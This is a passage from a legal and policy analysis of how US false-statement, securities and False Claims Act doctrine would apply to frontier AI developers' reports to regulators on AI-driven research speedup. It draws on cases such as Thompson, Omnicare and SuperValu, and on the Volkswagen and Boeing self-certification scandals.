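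Bronston arguably shouldn't protect evasive reports either. The Court distinguished perjury from fraud, where the speaker chooses which facts to present and how to arrange them. A developer writing a 40-page report has that freedom, and no lawyer is there to ask a follow-up question. But federal appeals courts have applied the literal-truth defense to section 1001 too. The blog Federal Tax Crimes (2025), whose author writes textbooks on tax procedure, corrected an earlier edition's claim that true but misleading statements could violate section 1001, because a later appeals court decision had held otherwise.

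### Thompson and the missing word "misleading"

Patrick Thompson, a Chicago alderman, took out three loans totaling $219,000 from one bank. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collecting the debt. Thompson told the agency that he had borrowed $110,000, which was true but left out what he borrowed later. Prosecutors charged him under section 1014, which covers false statements meant to influence the FDIC and various lenders. He served four months in prison, according to Howe, in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges*.

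In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 1014 does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Congress had banned "misleading" statements in other laws but left the word out of this one, and the justices presumed the omission was deliberate, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update*.

Section 1014 does not cover AI reports, but the reasoning extends easily to Section 1001, which also lacks the word "misleading". Section 1001 does ban "fraudulent" statements, and a prosecutor could argue that this covers half-truths, but the appeals courts' decisions make that argument unlikely to succeed. The state AI laws do ban "misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could owe a civil fine in California for a sentence that would not be a crime in a federal report.

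The justices agreed that context can make a statement false, so Thompson didn't win outright. Mermelstein, a lawyer at the Missouri Public Defender, notes that Thompson's side conceded that the same words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $219,000?" The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether a reasonable jury could find the statements false in their actual context.

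### Gaudin and the agency's decision

In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the jury must decide whether a false statement is material under section 1001. The defendant had obtained inflated appraisals for houses and sold them to friends or relatives who took out government-insured mortgages. The jury convicted him after the trial judge told them that the false statements were material. The Justice Department's *Materiality* guidance says the ruling probably extends to other crimes with a materiality requirement, including perjury.

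To decide whether a statement was material, jurors have to know which decision the agency was making. That was easy in Gaudin's case because housing officials could testify about why they wanted accurate information on a loan. An official who only files speedup reports would be a poor witness. The government has to prove only that the lie could have influenced a decision, not that it did, but the agency must have had some decision to make. The agency could help future prosecutors by stating on the form what it uses the figure for, such as choosing which developers to inspect or deciding whether to approve a model. Testimony from an official who had used earlier reports to make such choices would help even more.

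### Hiding a fact

Section 1001 also makes it a crime to conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". This offense doesn't require a false statement, but courts do require a legal duty to disclose the fact. Doyle explains that the duty must come from a statute or regulation that calls for specific information. One appeals court held that a federal employee's general ethical duty to report waste and fraud was not specific enough.

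The duty to disclose must also exist before the person starts talking. David Safavian, a senior federal procurement official, asked an ethics office whether he could join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland, and left out some facts about Abramoff's business. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected the theory that asking for advice obliged Safavian to disclose everything relevant. Similarly, a developer that volunteers a few figures to CAISI is not allowed to lie about them, but it probably has no duty to disclose the rest.

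*Thompson* does not seem to have weakened the concealment offense. According to CaseMine's *United States v. Sabaini*, a federal appeals court in December 2025 upheld the concealment conviction of a defendant who had not told a federal agency about an informant's unauthorized drug deal while the agency was considering using the informant. The court declined to extend *Thompson* to a law that expressly bans hiding facts.

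### A true 40% and a missing estimate

Suppose a developer accurately tells a federal agency that AI wrote 40% of the code it merged last quarter, but omits its internal estimate that AI has doubled the speed of its research. Readers conclude that AI is a useful assistant to a mostly human research team.

Whether anyone has committed a crime depends mostly on what the agency asked. The table assumes that the person responsible knew about the internal estimate, meant to deceive the agency, and knew that this was unlawful.

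| Wording of the form | The company's answer | Likely result under section 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe your use of AI in research." | AI wrote 40% of merged code | No crime: the answer is true, and the form asks for no particular figure |
| "What share of merged code did AI write?" | 40% | No crime: the answer is true and complete |
| "What is your best estimate of your research speedup?" | AI wrote 40% of merged code | Probably no false statement: the answer is evasive, as Bronston's was |
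| "What is your best estimate of your research speedup?" | 1.4 | False statement |
| "List every internal estimate of research speedup made this quarter." | "None" | False statement, and concealment if a law or regulation requires the list |

In the third row, the agency can see that the company hasn't answered, so it should send the form back. It might also have a concealment case if a regulation required the estimate, although it would be hard to call an openly evasive answer a trick. An online form that accepts only a number for the estimate would prevent the problem.

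The fourth row depends on a clear definition of speedup, since the records in the earlier example supported both 1.24 and 1.90. Courts won't uphold a conviction based on the answer to a question so vague that nobody could know what it meant. But a speaker who understood the question can't avoid liability by finding an ambiguity in it later. Suppose an executive wrote in an email, "They want the overall figure, which is 1.9, but 1.24 is easier to live with." That would be strong evidence for the prosecution. Without it, the executive could say that 1.24 seemed like the natural reading, and a jury might well have a reasonable doubt.

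The question in the last row is the best of these for catching an omission, and the certificate proposed earlier requires the same list. If the company attached that certificate to its true 40% figure, an executive who knew about the doubling would be signing a false statement, which could be perjury if signed under penalty of perjury.

### Reports that go only to a state

Frontier developers currently send their confidential summaries of risks from internal use to state agencies, and section 1001 covers only federal matters. Courts have extended the section to some statements made to state and local bodies. For example, an appeals court applied it to false payroll reports that a contractor gave a state transportation agency, because federal money was paying for the highway. Some courts have considered whether the agency itself receives federal support, which California's Office of Emergency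 Services does. But no federal program funds or supervises the summaries required by SB 53, so a prosecution on that theory would be risky.

The wire fraud statute would not easily cover false reports to a state regulator. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that a state's unissued license is not property in the state's hands. A developer that lies to avoid regulation likewise takes nothing from the state that the law counts as property.

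California's perjury law, section 118 of its Penal Code, covers statements signed under penalty of perjury as well as those made under oath, with a maximum of four years in prison. Section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. This could help prosecutors convict an executive who swore to an unqualified figure without checking it. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to swear to the summary, so perjury law doesn't apply to it.

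Prosecutors in California could try bringing charges under section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office. They would have to persuade a court that a confidential risk summary counts as an instrument, a word that suggests deeds and liens more than a discussion of research methods.

New York's criminal law fits better. Section 175.30 of its Penal Law makes it a misdemeanor to give a public office a written document while knowing that it contains false information and that the office will keep it in its records. The law defines such documents broadly enough to include computer data, and a summary sent to the Department of Financial Services should qualify. The maximum sentence is 364 days in jail. If the person also intended to defraud the state, the crime becomes a felony with a maximum sentence of four years. Neither version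 expressly requires the false information to be material, so prosecutors may not have to prove that the department would have acted on it.

New York also punishes false statements on forms with a legally authorized warning that lying on them is a crime. The department could probably use its rulemaking power to add that warning to the summary. This would be much simpler than a new perjury clause and would produce some of the same caution in the filer. California's legislature could go further by adding one sentence that requires a signature under penalty of perjury.

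### Knowledge spread among employees

All these crimes require that somebody knew a statement was false, which is a serious obstacle to prosecution in a large company. Suppose an analyst estimates that AI has doubled the speed of research. A manager tells the legal department that AI "helps mostly with coding". A lawyer who has seen only the coding data enters a speedup of 1.4 on the form, and an executive signs it. The analyst never sees the form, and neither the lawyer nor the executive has heard of the estimate. The company has filed a false report, but possibly no employee knowingly made a false statement.

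A company is generally responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. That rule assumes some employee committed a crime. In 1987 a federal appeals court went further in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew and treat it as the bank's knowledge.

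Other courts have been skeptical of combining employees' knowledge in this way. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC. Even if prosecutors can combine what different employees knew, they can't combine intent, because three people who each meant well have not planned to deceive anyone. Section 1001 requires willfulness, so the Bank of New England approach probably wouldn't be enough. The European Commission avoided this problem when it fined Facebook, because its rules allowed it to find the company negligent.

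Judges can give jurors an "ostrich instruction", which says that a person who took steps to avoid learning the truth counts as having known it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a health care fraud conviction in a case where the judge had given this instruction, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Musselman* (2026). An executive who told researchers never to send speedup estimates to the people writing the report would be in danger, but one who simply didn't ask for the estimates would probably be safe, at least from prison.

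Prosecutors can also charge someone who didn't sign the report, even if the signer is innocent. Federal law treats a person who willfully causes someone else to commit a forbidden act as if they had committed it themselves. If a research manager changed a figure from 2 to 1.4 and passed it to an unsuspecting executive, the manager could be charged. But charging an individual employee does not guarantee a conviction. A jury acquitted a Boeing pilot accused of misleading regulators.

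A regulator could make knowledge easier to prove by requiring the company to name the people who produced each estimate, send them the final report, and keep their replies. An analyst who had calculated 2 would then see if the report gave the company's best estimate as 1.4, and could object in writing. An executive who filed the report anyway would have trouble claiming not to have known about the discrepancy.

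## When an estimate or forecast counts as false

An executive accused of filing a false speedup figure can reply that it was only an estimate, and that colleagues had made different ones. Suppose a developer has three internal estimates of the speedup for the same quarter. A study of how long tasks take gives 1.3, the head of research thinks it is 1.8, and a staff survey gives 2.5. The company reports 1.3 and doesn't mention the others. An investigator could prove that all three estimates exist, but no one could establish which is right.

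US courts have mostly dealt with false estimates and forecasts in lawsuits over share sales and government payments. The laws in those cases don't cover a confidential report to a safety regulator. But judges may look to them when interpreting "misleading" in the state AI laws, and legislators can copy the parts that work.

### Opinions that mislead

Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public, it wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue over a false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

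The Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) held that an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. If a chief executive says that her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market, and a rival has just launched a sharper one, her statement is false. If she says she believes it, and she does, her statement is true. But an opinion can still break the law in three ways:

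- **The speaker doesn't hold it.** The executive knows that her TVs are only second best.
- **It contains a false fact.** She says she believes her TVs are the best because they use a patented technology, and they don't.
- **It leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect.** A company says it believes its conduct is lawful, but it never asked a lawyer, or its lawyers disagreed.

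Suppose the developer wrote, "We estimate that AI multiplied the speed of our research by 1.3." If the executives who approved this sentence believed the figure was 1.8, they misstated their own opinion. If they added that the estimate was "based on all our internal data", that claim was also false, because they had ignored the survey.

The omission is harder to judge. The Court said that a company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior lawyers approved. A developer with six careful studies near 1.3 and one rough survey at 2.5 could probably leave out the survey. But this developer reported the lowest of three estimates that averaged about 1.87. Readers expect an opinion to fit the information the developer had, and 1.3 fits it badly unless the developer had good reasons to distrust the other two estimates, for instance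 if the survey asked only about coding.

The Court also noted that a specific figure suggests more research. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" sounds as if somebody counted them, while "enough supply" does not. A company that writes "1.3 times" therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that writes "somewhat faster".

Omnicare argued that companies would stop sharing opinions if they could be liable for them. The Court saw no reason to expect this and thought that discouraging misleading opinions was "all to the good", Courthouse News reported. However, a company selling shares wants to tell investors about itself, while a developer reporting confidentially to a regulator has much less reason to volunteer an opinion. The regulator therefore has to ask for a number.

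Under *Omnicare*, section 11 does not make a company liable when an executive states an opinion she doesn't hold, if the opinion happens to be correct. If the same rule applied to speedup figures, a developer that reported 1.3 without believing it could say that 1.3 might have been right, and nobody could disprove it. A form that asks for the company's best estimate, as proposed earlier for sworn statements, avoids this problem.

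### Half-truths and silence

The Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned securities fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5(b). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit for shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%.

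An investor sued, arguing that a separate SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose the problem. The Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure silence, even if another rule required the company to speak. To win, an investor must point to something the company said and show that the omission made it misleading.

Reporting a speedup of 1.3 without mentioning 1.8 and 2.5 could be a half-truth. If the developer had published no speedup figure, investors would probably have had nothing to sue over. *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, warns that the ruling could encourage companies to keep quiet about troubling topics.

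Section 11 penalizes leaving out a fact "required to be stated", and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. The state AI laws' bans on misleading statements are closer to Rule 10b-5(b) than to Section 11, so a legislature that wants a speedup figure should require one and set a penalty for leaving it out.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for companies' forecasts, hoping that companies would publish more of them. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company can defeat an investor's lawsuit over a forecast in two main ways. It can show that it labeled the forecast as such and added "meaningful" warnings about important factors that could change the result. It can also win if the investor fails to prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

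Suppose the three figures in the example were forecasts for next year, and the developer told investors that it expected a speedup of 1.3. It would probably be protected if it also warned that the speedup could be much higher should its next model perform as well as early tests suggested. Some courts and many commentators think that good warnings protect a company even if its executives knew the forecast was false, because the law puts "or" between the two defenses. The SEC has argued that courts should judge a company's warnings in light of what the company already knew.

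Without a warning, the company would still be protected if no executive who approved the forecast knew it was too low, even though the researchers knew.

The safe harbor has several limits:

- It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act.
- It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC.
- It excludes initial public offerings, tender offers and financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules. A forecast that Anthropic made in connection with its November offering would get no protection.
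- A company loses it for three years after certain convictions or antifraud orders.
- It covers forecasts of financial results, management's plans and the assumptions behind them. A speedup forecast probably qualifies if it supports a revenue forecast or a product schedule, but an estimate for last quarter does not.

The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* contains a parallel rule for lawsuits under the 1933 act.

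Critics object that such a rule rewards developers whose lawyers paste in a page of boilerplate warnings and whose executives avoid asking what the researchers expect. Defenders reply that strict liability would reward vagueness. If developers were penalized whenever a forecast turned out wrong, whatever they had believed when they made it, they would write that AI "may affect the pace of our research", which is nearly impossible to disprove.

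There is little sign that the safe harbor for forecasts achieved its purpose. The SEC observed that companies didn't use it to publish more or better forecasts, according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. One explanation was that courts had given little guidance on how it worked.

An AI regulator could protect honest judgments while being stricter about the facts behind them. A developer that forecast 1.3 and ended up at 2.5 should owe no penalty if it believed its forecast and disclosed its method and the two higher forecasts. It should lose that protection if it hid them, no matter how many warnings it gave. If the form requires a number, the company also can't give a vague answer instead.

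### Ambiguous questions and actual beliefs

A developer might also say that it misunderstood the question. "Research speedup" could mean the speedup on individual tasks, which would make 1.3 a reasonable answer.

Two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway, tried a similar defense under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for government money. Medicare and Medicaid often paid pharmacies no more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. The companies gave many customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices. According to the people suing them, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of one cholesterol drug while reporting prices as high as $108.

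An appeals court ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have thought that "usual and customary" meant the retail price. It considered the companies' own beliefs irrelevant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this view in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). A company that believed its claim was false when it submitted it can't defend itself with an innocent reading that its lawyers thought of later.

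The opinion attached to the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) in a case against the insurer Cigna compares this to a road sign that tells drivers to keep to "reasonable speeds". The sign is vague, but if a police officer has told a driver that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, the driver can't excuse driving at 80 by saying that someone else might have read the sign differently.

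In the three-estimate example, the developer would be in a similar position if its staff had told the executives that the form asked about research as a whole and that the answer was about 1.8. If the executives had honestly thought the form asked about task times, they would have made a mistake but would not have knowingly filed a false figure.

In 2025 a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims, but the company still won because the jury also found that the claims had caused the government no loss. The trial judge's *Opinion and Order* (Myerscough, 2025) left the judgment in place. Both sides appealed, and the *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* supports the company. A false speedup figure might cost the government no money, so a penalty for inaccurate AI reports should not depend on financial loss.

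### Eli Lilly's low prices

The drugmaker Eli Lilly had a reason to report low figures, because the rebates it paid the government rose with the average price it received for its drugs. Lilly calculated that average itself. If it sold a drug to a wholesaler for $10 and raised the price to $11 before the wholesaler resold it, the wholesaler had to give Lilly the extra dollar, but Lilly reported only the $10.

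The government let companies make "reasonable assumptions" where the rules gave no specific guidance, and Lilly said it had done so, but a jury found that it had knowingly reported false prices. In *United States ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly and Company*, the appeals judge Kolar (2025) described several facts that would look just as bad in a case about an AI developer's speedup estimate. Lilly had to keep the material behind its calculations but had no documents from 2005 to 2011 justifying the exclusion. An executive who certified the prices relied on a subordinate and didn't recall reading the rebate agreement. When the government audited Lilly's method, the company mentioned the exclusion once, in a footnote to a 79-page response.

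Lilly had explained the exclusion more fully in a 2011 letter, but the agency had told companies it would not review such letters. The appeals court expressed "dismay at the government's lethargy", according to a court filing by Eli Lilly (2026).

In a later filing, Eli Lilly (2026) argued that the appeals court had contradicted *SuperValu* by treating an unreasonable reading of the rules as evidence of a guilty mind. It added that much of the industry had read the rules the same way and that three judges on another appeals court had found that reading reasonable. Lilly's argument is serious because a company can sincerely believe something unreasonable. But the missing records and the footnote were also evidence of what Lilly believed. In May 2026 the Supreme Court let the $194 million award stand without comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly Rebuffed by Supreme Court on $194 Million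 Medicaid Award* (2026).

### Choosing a standard

The table shows how each test would probably treat the developer that reported only 1.3, if the figure appeared in the kind of document each law covers.

| Test | Executives believed 1.8 | Executives honestly believed 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11, share offerings (*Omnicare*) | False, unless 1.3 happened to be right | Misleading if readers would expect to hear about the other estimates; otherwise permitted |
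| Rule 10b-5(b), securities fraud (*Macquarie*) | False | Possibly a half-truth, but the investor must also prove a guilty state of mind |
| False Claims Act, government payments (*SuperValu*) | Knowingly false | Permitted, unless they knew of a serious risk that it was wrong |
| 1995 safe harbor, private securities suits | No protection for last quarter's figure; warnings might protect a forecast | No protection for last quarter's figure; a forecast is protected |

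The results differ mainly because the laws require different states of mind. Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Negligence is easier to prove than any of these, since it requires only a lack of reasonable care.

| Standard | What the executives did |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Believed the answer was 1.8 and reported 1.3 |
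| Deliberate ignorance | Suspected the survey would show a higher figure and told staff not to send it |
| Recklessness | Saw 1.8 and 2.5, knew that 1.3 was probably too low, and filed it anyway |
| Negligence | Never asked whether anyone else had made an estimate |

The Supreme Court defined recklessness in *SuperValu* as being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It left open whether an executive who missed an obvious risk could also be reckless under the False Claims Act. An AI law that covered only executives who were aware of the risk would again reward them for not asking about it.

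A negligence standard would fix this, but it would be hard to apply to the estimate itself. Even METR's inside assessment of Anthropic left a wide range, so a court would struggle to call an estimate of 1.3 unreasonable. A court could much more easily decide whether a company searched its files, kept its records and followed its stated method.

The standard of fault should probably depend on the penalty. Prison should require actual knowledge, and large turnover-based fines should require at least recklessness, including deliberate ignorance. Negligence in collecting and recording the evidence should be enough for smaller fines. This would not be a big change in California, where SB 53's good-faith exception already works much like a negligence standard.

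### Making estimates easier to check

Any legal standard will be easier for investigators to apply if companies report their estimates in a form that leaves less room for argument. A regulator could require four things.

The developer could report a range with a stated confidence, such as a best estimate of 1.8 with 80% confidence that the figure lies between 1.3 and 2.5. This is more honest than a single number, and an investigator can compare it with the ranges in internal documents. The regulator should set the confidence level. Otherwise, one company might report a 50% range and another a 95% range, and the first would look more certain than it was because its range would be narrower.

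If every developer had to run the same task study with the same baseline, none could try three methods and report the lowest result. The parties in the SuperValu case litigated the meaning of "usual and customary" for more than a decade, and a good definition would prevent some of those disputes. But methods go out of date, as METR found when programmers refused to work without AI. Developers should therefore report both the result of the fixed method and their own best estimate, and explain any gap. If the regulator lets developers make assumptions, it should read them and object to bad ones.

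**Discarded estimates.** The developer would list 1.8 and 2.5 next to 1.3 and explain why it rejected them. The certificate proposed earlier includes such a list. The list should appear near the front of the report, since a footnote on page 60 would satisfy the rule but few people would read it. Staff might stop discussing the subject if the list had to include every guess in a chat channel, so the rule should cover only estimates that someone sent to a senior manager or used in a decision.

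A developer could forecast next quarter's results and later be scored on its accuracy. If its 80% ranges are well judged, about 16 out of 20 should contain the actual result. But the developer could game a simple count by making most of its ranges far too wide.

Statisticians avoid this with an interval score, for which lower is better. The score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearest end of the range. (The multiplier is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss.) Suppose the fixed method gives 1.8 next quarter:

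| Forecast range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 2.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.2 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 4.2 |

A company that wants a low average score does best by reporting the range it believes. It might still accept a high score to avoid a limit on its research, or understate both the forecast and the later result. The regulator should therefore also score forecasts of things outsiders can measure, such as benchmark results or loss on text the developer has never seen. If a developer's models keep beating its forecasts, an inspector would have good reason to ask for the forecasts its managers use, though the forecasters may just be too cautious.

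## Volkswagen and Boeing: false information in certified self-reporting

For years Volkswagen certified that its diesel cars met American pollution limits. In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads and measured one pollutant at up to 35 times the legal limit. Boeing left officials in part of its regulator with outdated information about a new airliner's flight-control software, and they learned the truth only after a crash. In both industries, as with frontier AI, the government relied heavily on what companies told it about their own products.

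### How the cars passed the test

The Clean Air Act bars carmakers from selling new cars in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A carmaker must apply every model year. It tests its own cars, submits the results, describes each device that changes how the emission controls work, and has an authorized representative sign the application. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates for cars sold in that state.

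The official emissions test takes place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers, and follows a published pattern of speeds. In its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had written software to recognize this pattern. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back sharply on the road. The law calls such software a defeat device. Volkswagen later added a second check, the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody steers the car during the test.

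Supervisors had chosen this approach in 2006, after they realized they could not build a diesel engine that met a new limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and still attracted enough buyers. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had a similar problem with a larger engine. Cleaning its exhaust properly would have taken more urea solution, which required a bigger tank and left a smaller trunk.

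Each application to the EPA came with a signed statement that, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", the emission controls would not cause pollution that posed an unreasonable risk to public health, except as the standards allowed. The statement covered what the whole group knew, so a signer in Michigan who had never heard of the software could still sign something false. An AI law could borrow this wording to cover cases where estimates never reach the executive who signs. The wording would help more with fines than with prison sentences, since a prosecutor seeking prison would still have to find a person who knew the statement was false.

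Many people at Volkswagen did know about the software. In the fall of 2006, lower-level engineers objected to it and took the matter to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 some cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road. They explained this to two senior supervisors using a document, which both supervisors told them to destroy.

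### The West Virginia road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned the study that exposed the cars, but it was not looking for fraud. It wanted to use models that met the stricter American limits to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline by the university's engine research center, CAFEE (2019). Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recorded that the center received about $69,000 for the work.

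For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five California routes that included highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about 10 times the limit.

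The two worst cars also went through the official test at CARB's own laboratory, and both passed easily. The limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometer. The first car emitted 0.022 grams in the laboratory, about half the limit, so it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. A regulator that checked Volkswagen's numbers by repeating the official test would have confirmed them.

Even a road test could have missed the problem on some routes. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, the second car's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

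The study did not name the cars or accuse anyone of cheating, and it warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles. WVU Today (2015) later confirmed that the two cars with the worst results were Volkswagens.

### Explanations and admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force to answer regulators' questions. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. That October, employees told CARB that the gap between laboratory and road emissions came from driving patterns and technical faults. The company offered supposed fixes and, in December, a voluntary recall. One software update changed the cars but also helped them detect emissions tests more reliably.

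With these explanations, Volkswagen hid the defeat device for well over a year, although CARB could test the cars itself and asked increasingly specific questions. The regulators' strongest leverage was refusing to certify the 2016 models until they had a satisfactory answer. On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would continue the concealment at the next day's meeting with CARB. An employee at the meeting disobeyed and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device on September 3, and the EPA announced the violation on September 18.

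The cheating on the larger engine took longer to come out. In March 2015 Audi employees assured CARB that the engine did not have the smaller engine's problem, and CARB approved it the next day. In November, more than six weeks after the scandal became public, Volkswagen was still denying that it had cheated on the larger engine. Audi admitted the cheating to the EPA 17 days later.

Shortly before the September admission, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

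### Fines and prison sentences

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The $4.3 billion total comes to about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars. Separate settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion dealt with the cars already on the road and the environmental harm. Connor (2025) reported in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* that the company put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion.

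Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who had calibrated the software to recognize the American tests, pleaded guilty and cooperated with investigators. He got 40 months, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the American office that dealt with regulators, got seven years, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. Agents had arrested him in Miami during a visit. Most of the others American prosecutors charged were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

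German courts moved slowly. In 2023 Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million after admitting his role, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. In May 2025, almost ten years after Volkswagen's admission, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. It sentenced Jens Hadler, a former head of diesel engine development, to four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The most senior of the four, Heinz-Jakob Neusser, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months, according to AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025). The fourth manager's sentence was also suspended.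 The verdicts were not yet final at the time.

Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, was supposed to stand trial with them, but the court separated his case because of his health. Prosecutors alleged that he knew about the software by May 2014. He denies responsibility, and when the court convicted the others it was unclear whether his trial would resume.

### Delegated certification at Boeing

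The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before American airlines can fly it. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes employees of the manufacturer to do much of the checking, which includes reviewing designs and test results and deciding whether a part meets the FAA's standards. Nobody outside the company knows the airplane as well as they do. But Boeing pays the employees who check its airplanes, so one who delays a new airplane on the FAA's behalf also causes trouble for their own employer.

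On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated much of the safety review of the flight controls, including new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up during a certain kind of sharp, high-speed turn. MCAS corrected this by automatically pushing the nose down. Airline pilots were unlikely to fly that turn with passengers on board, but the airplane had to handle it properly to be approved.

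The false information that Boeing later admitted to concerned pilot training, not the delegated checks. A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided for itself what training pilots needed. If it found the MAX similar enough to the previous 737, pilots could prepare with a few hours of lessons on a computer or tablet. If not, they might need time in a full flight simulator, which would cost airlines a lot more and make the MAX less attractive to them. Avoiding simulator training was one of Boeing's stated objectives for the design.

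### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could switch on only in the high-speed turn, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing then expanded MCAS to work at speeds as low as 0.2 times the speed of sound, which includes takeoff and landing. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing disclosed this change to the FAA staff judging whether the airplane was safe to fly, but not to the training group. The two groups had different managers and reporting lines. In August 2016 the training group provisionally decided that pilots did not need the simulator.

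Three months later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX ("Boeing Employee-1" in the agreement), noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a fellow Boeing pilot, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the pilot replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. Boeing admitted that the two pilots then knowingly concealed the change. In emails that November and the following January, Forkner asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report, saying it operated outside normal flight. The group agreed, and pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

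On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned only after this crash that MCAS could operate at low speeds. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 more. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The United States grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

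Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can move an airplane's flight controls without the pilot's input, even if the FAA has delegated the review. The act keeps the system of delegation but tries to make the delegates more independent by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and forbidding managers to interfere with them. It also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

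### The case against Boeing

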